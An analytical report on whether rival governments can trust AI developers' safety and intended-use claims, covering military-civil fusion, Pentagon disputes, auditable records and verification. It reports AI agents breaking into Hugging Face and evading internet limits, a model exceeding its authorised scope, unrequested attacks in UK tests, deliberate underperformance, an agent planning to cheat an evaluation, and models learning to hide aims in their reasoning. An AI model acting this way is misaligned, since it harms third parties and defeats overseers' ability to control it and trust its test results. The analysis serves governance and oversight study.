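OpenAI has also halted work that it wanted to continue. The training pauses in August followed the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI announced a wider halt, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

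These decisions were expensive because idle training hardware still costs money and a delayed product earns nothing. In Quek's terms these are mostly sunk costs, so they don't commit OpenAI to pausing again. A rival could still treat the decisions as some evidence that OpenAI is careful, if a careless company would not have paused.

How much a rival learns from a developer's pause depends heavily on who else knew about the fault. If the fault is already in the news, even a careless developer will probably pause, because customers and politicians are watching, so the rival learns little. If only the company's own staff know about it, a careless developer is more likely to carry on, so a pause is much better evidence of care.

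The August pauses belong with the public cases, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in a month earlier. The reason for the September halt is disputed. OpenAI says it acted after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connects the halt to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a senator had also opened an investigation of the company. Both explanations could be true, and an outsider cannot tell which was decisive.

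The shelved release is the best evidence of restraint. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, so it doesn't look like a publicity move. But OpenAI was already in trouble by then, and another runaway agent would have added to it, so even a fairly cynical company might have held the model back. An army would also have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions. The reported decision concerned a public release, so a rival would still want to know whether OpenAI kept using the model internally or offered it to the US government.

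If public pressure does explain the pauses, that would still be useful for Beijing to know, because pressure from senators and customers may outlast any particular chief executive. However, much of the pressure came from harm to an American company and intrusions on American government sites. American politicians might not have pressed as hard over a break-in at a Chinese ministry, and some might have welcomed it.

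### What the companies' record reveals about their governments

American developers' scores vary widely, which suggests that American policy does not determine how they behave. The scores range from Anthropic's C+ to xAI's F in the 2026 safety index, and from 83% to 13% in the White House study, in which all but one or two of the companies are American. Stanford HAI found that openness depends mainly on what each company chooses to prioritise, with little sign of incentives common to the industry. A foreign government that judged the United States by Anthropic's record, or by xAI's, would mostly learn about that company's management.

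The inference is stronger in one respect for Chinese developers, because their record may reveal something about what the Chinese state requires. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own initiative. But their security assessments are unpublished, so an American official has few ways to find out whether the companies comply.

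The US government can control a developer when it wants to. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the government tolerates the releases it doesn't stop. They have less reason to hold it responsible for a company's tests and training runs, because it may not know about them. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found evidence that two of the sixteen companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information about risks with the government, but found none for the others. State law has since added some reporting, though much of it goes to California rather than the federal government.

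The companies can know just as little about how the government uses their models. When reporters asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Anthropic could therefore keep every promise in its policy and still be unable to tell a foreign government how the American military uses its models.

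So a developer's record is a poor guide to whether its government is restrained or aggressive, but it is more useful for judging accidents. After the incidents of 2026, a government that finds an American AI agent on its network has good reason to consider that a test or training run went wrong, and that the company may not have noticed yet. The same incidents would also help an aggressive government, which could carry out a deliberate attack and call it another misconfigured test. The victim could not tell the difference from the intrusion alone. It would need to see the developer's records of the instructions the agent received.

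## Statements of intended use and military-civil fusion

AI companies say what their models are for as well as how they test them. A foreign government has even less reason to rely on the statements about purpose, because customers, including some armies, decide how to use a model, often long after the company has made those statements.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses two variables to explain the problem, both devised by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe for technologies with civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When military and civilian uses look alike, a rival has to inspect closely before it can believe a claim of civilian use. When the technology is widespread, a close inspection also exposes business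 and military secrets unrelated to the claim, so governments tend to refuse it.

During the Cold War, space rockets became easier to distinguish from ballistic missiles. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their ballistic missile forces. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the superpowers were putting their missiles in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. American analysts could now tell the two apart from a distance, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. When a Soviet official said that a particular rocket was for launching satellites, the claim was easier to believe because the Americans could check it themselves.

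Biotechnology is a harder case, as the Soviet germ weapons organisation Biopreparat showed. A plant with a fermenter may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons, according to War on the Rocks, so an inspection could expose them.

Foundation models do badly on both variables. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, examines the stages of making and using a model and finds that training data and algorithms reveal very little about its purpose, and chips only slightly more. Software built for a particular job is easier to classify, and military hardware is easier still. Models also become harder to classify as they improve, because skills such as long-term planning are useful to both companies and militaries.

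Hickey suggests thinking of this as a conversion rate. If an x per cent improvement at civilian tasks makes a model y per cent better at military ones, the rate is y/x. A rate near 1 means that a rival should worry about every civilian advance. In 2024 he thought the rate was low because models were too unreliable for most military work. Claude's reported role in the American strikes on Iran suggests that the rate has risen, though nobody seems to have measured it.

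### One model in a hospital and a targeting cell

Suppose a developer publicly releases a model's weights and describes the model as an assistant for offices and clinics. A hospital uses it to rank 40 chest scans by urgency. An army's targeting cell, the staff who choose what to attack, downloads the same model and uses it to rank 40 buildings by how likely they are to contain a command post. In both cases, the model reads images and reports and returns a ranked list with reasons.

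| Evidence | Hospital | Targeting cell | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Identical | Identical | Anyone, but it settles nothing |
| Computers | A small server room | A small server room | Satellites see only the building |
| Questions and answers | Patients' records | Satellite images, intercepted calls | The user, and the developer if it hosts the model |
| Further training | Labelled scans | Labelled military sites | The user and any contractor |
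| Purchase records | A health authority's tender | A military unit's tender, often secret | Anyone, if the buyer publishes them |
| Results | Treatment | Strikes | Patients, or the enemy afterwards |

An inspector who compared the civilian and military copies of a model would find no difference between them. The best evidence of intended use is in the questions each user asks the model and the further training they give it, which neither would want to show a foreigner. Further training also costs far less than the original training, so an army can adapt a civilian model without buying the chips or building the data centre that might have revealed its plans.

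The developer's description may have been sincere when it published the model, but as Hickey writes, "Whether a system is civilian or military depends on who the user is." The developer can speak only for users it knows about, and it knows very little about people who download the model. If it hosts the model itself, it can see users' accounts and questions, but an army will usually want a copy on its own network.

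Knowing who uses a model doesn't always show whether the use is military, either. In March 2025 a hospital run by the Central Theatre Command of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) announced that it was using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suggest treatments. An analyst who counted military users of DeepSeek's models would include the hospital, although its doctors were doing the same work as civilian doctors.

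Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing. This lack of evidence also makes honesty less useful, because a truthful developer has no better evidence to offer than a dishonest one.

### What military-civil fusion asks of Chinese companies

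An American official who reads a Chinese company's claim to be purely civilian knows that Chinese policy is to bring civilian companies into military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy, military-civil fusion, in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, it is meant mainly to help the armed forces use civilian research, industry and data.

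In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission for military-civil fusion, with Xi in charge. Other reforms made it easier for private companies to compete for military contracts, and local governments have invested in some of these companies. There are also industrial parks for such companies, including one in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. A registered military supplier can expect subsidies and a better reputation. The Chinese government has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but its aims seem much the same.

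Most of this is encouragement, but Chinese law also imposes duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian equipment in an emergency. Neither law obliges an AI company to supply the PLA in ordinary times, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help the intelligence services extends. The secrecy clause matters more to foreign readers, because a company that had received a request from those services would have to keep quiet about it, and readers could not tell from its denial whether it had been asked.

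### The evidence from military contracts

McFaul and his co-authors collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from drones and language models to logistics systems. They used language models to sort the notices and extract details, and checked a portion by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

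| Type of supplier | Organisations | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Companies that report no state ownership made up 72% of these suppliers but received about 26% of the disclosed money. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. They won 61% of their bids, compared with 63% for state-owned companies, although the notices list only the three most competitive bids.

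Some of this work was clearly military. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former designer of fighter aircraft, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. East China Normal University, which an Australian research institute had rated a low risk for military ties, won five contracts, including one for software that unmanned vehicles use to interpret their surroundings.

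The 72% figure probably makes the suppliers look more independent than they are, because the researchers classified companies by their own statements about ownership. The most successful company in this group, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company under American sanctions, which then sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek's own executives. The data also leave out secret contracts, and about a quarter of the notices give no contract value. McFaul and his co-authors say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the pattern they found, since China's private technology industry was growing quickly anyway.

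A bigger problem for judging civilian-use claims is that the study begins with organisations that won military contracts. It can't show how many Chinese AI companies have never bid for one, or how many suppliers had claimed to be purely civilian. An American official would need those numbers to work out how often such claims are false.

Some specialists think Washington exaggerates the policy's progress. In a 2021 CNAS report, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often treated China's ambitions for fusion as accomplished facts. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* says that China talked for decades about letting private companies bid for defence orders but did little. Private suppliers are now becoming a real force, it says, but bureaucracy and corruption still hinder them. The CSET researchers agree that state-owned companies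 remain protected from competition, especially for major weapons.

The sceptics are probably right about warships and fighters, but their argument is weaker for software. An army can download a capable model for free and pay a small company to install it, so a $170,000 contract may give it an important capability. Contract values are therefore a poor measure of how well military-civil fusion works in AI.

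### DeepSeek's and Alibaba's replies

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters's questions.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit can name a DeepSeek model in a tender without the company's help or knowledge. The number is therefore weak evidence of the company's own involvement. Other companies can also install the models. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating them. The PLA has also barred 100 Trust from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents, which is a reason not to take every claim in a procurement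 file at face value. The official claimed that DeepSeek had provided services directly to military research institutions, which would be much better evidence, but Reuters could not verify this.

According to a White House memo reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba denied the allegations and called them nonsense. The newspaper could not verify the memo's claims, and the underlying intelligence remained secret. Alibaba's large cloud business might have records of which customers used which services, but the company could hardly publish them without exposing its other customers. High integration therefore leaves Alibaba with no obvious way to prove its denial, even if it is true.

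### How Washington discounts civilian claims

Until 2020 American companies could ship certain controlled goods to civilian buyers in China for civilian use without a licence. The Commerce Department abolished this exception that year, citing the growing integration of civilian and military technology. From October 2022 it restricted the most advanced AI chips for practically any buyer in China, so a hospital and a missile laboratory faced much the same rule whatever use they declared. In January 2026 the department relaxed the rule for one powerful Nvidia chip, on conditions that included no military use, so a buyer's stated use again carried a little legal weight.

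The government also lists particular companies. Those on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence to buy American technology, and the Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". Congress defined that phrase to include contributors to military-civil fusion, a category that can cover companies that receive state help under the policy or operate in one of its industrial zones. In October 2024 the Chinese drone maker DJI sued over its place on the Pentagon's list, arguing in part that it forbids military use of its products. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that the company's policy was irrelevant because its drones had obvious military applications and had been used that way.

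There is a good argument for ignoring such statements when the goods are chips. If nobody can see how a chip is used after delivery, a rule based on the chip's power is safer than one based on the buyer's word. The lists are also far from complete. Most of the private companies and research institutions in the CSET study are not under American sanctions, so an American buyer can learn very little from an organization's absence from the lists.

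But discounting every claim of civilian use weakens a Chinese company's incentive to be honest. Suppose a company with no military customers could open its sales records to an outside auditor for $1 million, and that being believed would protect $20 million of foreign business. The audit is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of changing American officials' minds. If they have already decided to discount any such claim, the chance is zero and the company saves its money. Officials then see only unaudited claims, as they expected, and a company that does sell to the PLA can make the same ones.

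Disclosure can also backfire. When the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021, it relied largely on a state award to the company's founder and on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI. A judge blocked the listing two months later because this evidence was thin, and the Pentagon removed the company. Other Chinese firms could still conclude that it was unwise to advertise awards and investment plans. But they have reason to advertise them at home, and even to exaggerate their military usefulness, because officials subsidize it. Neither a boast on a Chinese website nor a denial in English is therefore very reliable evidence of whether a company does military work.

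CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI* quotes Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the contract study, as saying there is momentum in Washington towards "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". He and his co-authors would prefer decisions based on evidence about particular organisations. This would at least give an honest company some reason to supply that evidence.

### American companies under the same rule

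A Chinese official who applied Washington's rule to American AI companies would find that their statements of intended use have not lasted well. Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of that year it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

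Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used the company's software to analyse drone video. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on goals that include national security. A Chinese analyst who already regarded DeepMind as an extension of American power would have taken this as confirmation.

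Meta's policy failed in a different way, because Meta could not enforce it once the model weights were public. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the PLA had adapted one of its Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorised and broke its rules, which banned military use. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use the models.

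The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI made the companies' civilian image harder still to maintain. OpenAI and the Pentagon also described their contract differently. In its announcement that June, OpenAI mentioned improving health care for service members, simplifying purchasing data and helping with cyber defence. The Pentagon said in its notice that OpenAI would develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The two descriptions are compatible, since OpenAI was describing the office work and added that all uses had to follow its policies. But a foreign reader who relied on OpenAI's announcement would not have learned that the contract also covered warfighting.

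The United States has no policy called military-civil fusion, but if Beijing applied the American criteria, it would have to list most of the leading American developers. The main difference between the two systems is that American companies have the right to refuse to work with the Pentagon. In 2026, Anthropic tested how far that right held in practice.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

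The Pentagon had used Claude in various military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026, the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes", Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose. But the government rejected any restrictions, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

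On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. On 3 March Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Meanwhile the armed forces were using Claude in the war with Iran.

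Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record behind the government's actions as "slim". On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the first law applied only where an adversary might compromise a system, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A permanent injunction now blocks that designation and the related measures.

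The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate or interfere with a system, so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. The judges thought Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery. They also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a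 possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

As a result, Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies may still buy from the company. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request apparently still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

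### What the refusal tells Beijing

Chinese readers could follow the dispute in their own state media. In April, China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported that the dispute concerned fully autonomous weapons and the possible surveillance of American citizens.

Anthropic's refusal was expensive, so it is good evidence that the company cared about the two limits, but it is much weaker evidence about the government's plans. A government with no plans for either use might still have refused the limits, to keep a supplier from deciding in the middle of an operation what the contract allowed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, gave this reason in April, when the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, he wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech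 company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government on similar grounds, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A suspicious reader in Beijing could still conclude that the Pentagon had plans it did not want to admit, because it would seem to have lost very little by accepting limits on uses that did not interest it.

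OpenAI's behaviour gives this explanation some support. Hours after Trump's order, it announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and said that the contract included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the principles than to Anthropic's power to enforce them, or OpenAI's wording may have been looser. An aggressive government and one that was merely protective of its authority would probably both have rejected Anthropic's terms, so the rejection should change Beijing's view of American intentions only slightly.

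The limits would also have given China little protection. Surveillance of Americans does not threaten Beijing, and Anthropic was willing to let Claude help choose targets as long as people made the decisions. An American attack on Chinese forces could have met both conditions.

Beijing can learn more about whether a company's usage policy restrains the American government. The government lost access to a model it was using in a war, and a court found part of its response illegal. But it could turn to other suppliers, and the appeals court has held that a supplier's limits can count as a security risk. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the ruling stands, other developers will have more reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers,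 and Beijing will have more reason to ignore their usage policies.

No Chinese developer seems to have publicly refused to work with the PLA. That doesn't show that they all cooperate, since a company that declined a contract would have good reason to keep it quiet.

### Use statements that a rival could believe

A statement of intended use is easier to believe when the system can do only one job. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, the American naval missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a proposal to deploy it in the Black Sea against Iranian missiles because it would have been little use against Russian ones, so he did not have to trust the Americans' stated purpose. When the United States later put a land-based version in Romania, Russia objected that the launchers could also fire cruise missiles, so describing what the interceptors could do was no longer enough to reassure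 it.

A general-purpose model has no such limits, so a statement about one has to be specific in other ways. "Our AI serves humanity" is consistent with any conduct. A developer could instead say that during 2027 it will not sell, host or adapt a named model for any armed force, which a single contract notice could prove false. A government could promise that a named type of patrol boat will carry cameras and no weapons, and foreign sailors could check this with binoculars. Outsiders could not check a promise that the boat's software will not pick targets for other ships.

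Procurement records are useful for checking statements of intended use. The PLA publishes requests for proposals that CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities, probably because it wants to attract commercial suppliers who would not otherwise know what it needs. It could hide the requests if foreigners began to use them against Chinese companies, but it would then reach fewer bidders. The Pentagon also publishes its larger contracts, including OpenAI's. A notice that contradicts a state's declaration could destroy a rival's confidence in it, but finding no such notice should raise that confidence only a little, because secret purchases would not appear in either country's public records.

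The wording would have to account for obvious loopholes. A promise that covered only direct sales would allow a company like 100 Trust to install the model for the army. If the weights were downloadable, a promise that the army wouldn't use them would be worthless, because the developer can't control who does. The developer could promise only not to help the army use them.

Washington would also have to reward statements that turned out to be true. For instance, it could grant a Chinese company a one-year licence for a modest number of chips in return for a dated declaration about a named product, and refuse to renew the licence if a military contract contradicted the declaration. A company with military customers might still apply and hope that its contracts would stay secret, so the licence should be small enough that Washington could tolerate a false declaration. But the company would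 have more to lose by lying than it does now, when American officials discount its claim whether or not it is true.

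## Records that let an outsider check a declared process

Suppose a developer promises to test each version of a model before release and not to adapt any version for an army. Most of the evidence about whether it keeps this promise will be in its own files, because ordinary work on a model produces logs, test reports and signed approvals. Such a record is an auditable trace if an outsider can use it to check that the process took place. *Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025) argues that trust in military AI should rest on clear claims, evidence and accountability. Doctrines and safety frameworks contain claims, but most come with very little evidence.

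### One model from training to deployment

While a developer trains an imaginary model called Heron, the computers record which data and code they used, how long each chip ran and which employees opened the files. Testers then report what Heron can do, including a few results that suggest it could help with a cyber attack. Staff add filters and test it again.

Before release, the developer may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Heron's developer might argue that the model can plan an attack only when its filters are off, that the filters stop nearly all such requests, and that only vetted customers can switch them off. The developer would cite test results for each step. An executive then signs the approval. Once Heron is in use, the servers record which version each customer has and which filters are on, and staff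 open an incident ticket when something goes wrong.

| Trace | Who holds it | Claim it supports | How someone could falsify it | Secret it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and access logs | Developer, cloud provider | The developer trained Heron as described, and only certain people handled it | Leave a training run out | Training methods |
| Test reports | Developer, outside testers | Heron took the promised tests, with these results | Test a tamer version, or keep only the best of several attempts | Dangerous abilities and how to elicit them |
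| Sign-offs | Developer, perhaps its board | A named person approved the release beforehand | Backdate the signature | Who decides, and who objected |
| Safety case | Developer, perhaps a regulator | The evidence supports the stated use | Omit the evidence against it | Weak points in the safeguards |
| Incident tickets | Developer; a victim has its own records | Staff noticed problems and responded | Never open a ticket | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
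| Deployment settings | Developer, or an army that runs its own copy | Customers have the version that passed, with its filters on | Change the settings for the inspector's visit | Customers, including military ones |

These records are more useful together than separately. A good test report for Heron is of little use if customers received a different version, so an inspector would want to check that the file the testers examined matches the one on the servers. A forger would also have to make the false records consistent with each other and with any copies outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills.

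Safety cases are the hardest to check, because an inspector has to judge an argument as well as confirm that a document exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI work on the basis of internationally approved safety cases. But it mostly discusses limits on the computing power used in training, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for the ideal agreement to work.

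When a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, the records should include its tool use and its written reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping software tests. Training can make this evidence unreliable, because penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its aims there.

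Logs can also be incomplete by accident. In November 2025 OpenAI got a setting wrong while moving part of its service to new software, and lost some entries from its developer platform's audit logs. It had no alert for a fall in the number of entries, and found the fault in February 2026 only after customers reported it. A foreign inspector who found a three-month gap like this would probably have suspected that the entries were removed deliberately.

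### Fixing a report in time

A developer can commit itself to the contents of a sensitive report without publishing the report, by publishing a hash of it instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash. For Heron's test report, the procedure could work as follows.

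1. On 3 March the developer finishes the report and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It computes the hash of the whole file and publishes the 64 characters somewhere that it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper.
3. In October an inspector asks to see the report. The developer shows the file, including the random number, in a secure room.
4. The inspector computes the hash on a trusted computer and compares it with the one in the newspaper.

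Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short, formulaic report by hashing each likely version and looking for a match.

If the two hashes match, the inspector can be sure that nobody has changed the report since March. To cheat, the developer would have needed to prepare a flattering report and a damning one with the same hash. The best known general method for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years on a machine that makes a billion billion attempts per second.

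The report could still be false, because the developer could have invented the results on 2 March and hashed them the next day. The report's date could be false too, since the hash shows only that the file existed by the time of publication. The inspector also can't tell whether the report is complete. If the developer ran the tests five times, it could publish five hashes and show the inspector only the best report.

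Some of these gaps have partial remedies. The developer can publish a hash of its test plan before testing starts, number every hash and let the inspector choose which files to open. The inspector would then notice if the developer withheld a numbered file, but not if it ran a test and never recorded it.

Logs work similarly. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so deleting or changing one alters every later hash. The developer needs to publish only the latest hash each day. This would not have helped with OpenAI's missing entries, because they never reached the log.

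An army could use the same method for its strike approvals. Every hour, it could send a rival a single hash covering all its approvals. The rival would learn nothing from the hash itself, not even the number of strikes. After a disputed attack, the army could use a standard arrangement of hashes called a Merkle tree to reveal the relevant approval without showing the others. Officers could not then invent an approval a week after the strike, though they could still approve a target without looking at it properly.

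Publishing hashes takes so little effort that an aggressive state would do it as readily as a restrained one. It constrains the publisher slightly, but only if somebody will eventually open the files.

### Who would open the files

A developer can hire an auditor, as Anthropic does for the yearly review of its safety procedures. But the auditor has a financial incentive to please the developer and may see only what the developer chooses to show. Researchers have proposed assurance levels that would grade audits by how much the auditor could check, from a brief review of one system to continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to commission an audit.

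Embedded evaluators would see more, because they work inside the company for longer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for them on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The arrangement would be far more useful to a foreign government if the evaluators could publish without the company's permission and choose which files to open.

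Government institutes have less reason to please a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI would not have chosen to advertise that result. But Britain is an American ally, and Beijing might wonder whether the institute would publish something that embarrassed the Pentagon.

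Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It also provides for an external auditor, as well as internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton will lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". If the force oversees the accord, Chinese officials would be relying on auditors supervised by the head of American intelligence.

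Beijing would probably trust embedded evaluators and a foreign government's institute somewhat more than the accord's auditors, provided they could publish critical findings. A critical finding from any of them would be easier to believe than a clean one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer follows its declared process. One auditor always passes compliant developers but also passes half of the noncompliant ones. A clean report from this auditor raises Beijing's belief in compliance to 67%. A clean report from a second auditor of the same quality raises it to 80%, but only if the two auditors err independently. If both rely on the same doctored logs, the second report does not raise Beijing's belief any further.

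Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese state laboratory that vouched for a Chinese company, and the laboratory might find it harder to publish a bad result.

### Joint and neutral inspection

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons under some agreements, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checked civilian nuclear material for many states. Either approach could in principle work for AI. Marijan suggests a lighter arrangement, in which states would report voluntarily on their military AI and a neutral body, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross or a group of universities, would hold and assess the reports. The body's neutrality would make the assessments more credible, but it could assess only what the states had sent.

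Inspectors can also learn more than they need to check compliance. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn about his personal security from them and use that knowledge to attack his regime. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) uses his case to illustrate a general conflict between transparency and security, which disappears if inspectors learn only whether the state has complied.

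Their main answer is a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement. Both sides first read the program that will run the test. The developer then sends its model in encrypted form, and the inspector sends encrypted test questions. Secure hardware runs only the agreed program and releases only a short signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". This prevents the inspector from copying the model and the developer from preparing it for questions it has never seen. The program can also restrict which questions are allowed, to keep the inspector from using them to extract secrets.

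Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a small version of this kind of check with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so two rival states could not yet rely on them. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

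Even with perfect hardware, a state could train its model to do badly in tests on purpose. GPT-6 Astra proved able to underperform deliberately in tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 severely tested OpenAI's records. The company was measuring how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards for the evaluation but meant to keep the agents off the public internet. The agents reached it anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, read internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

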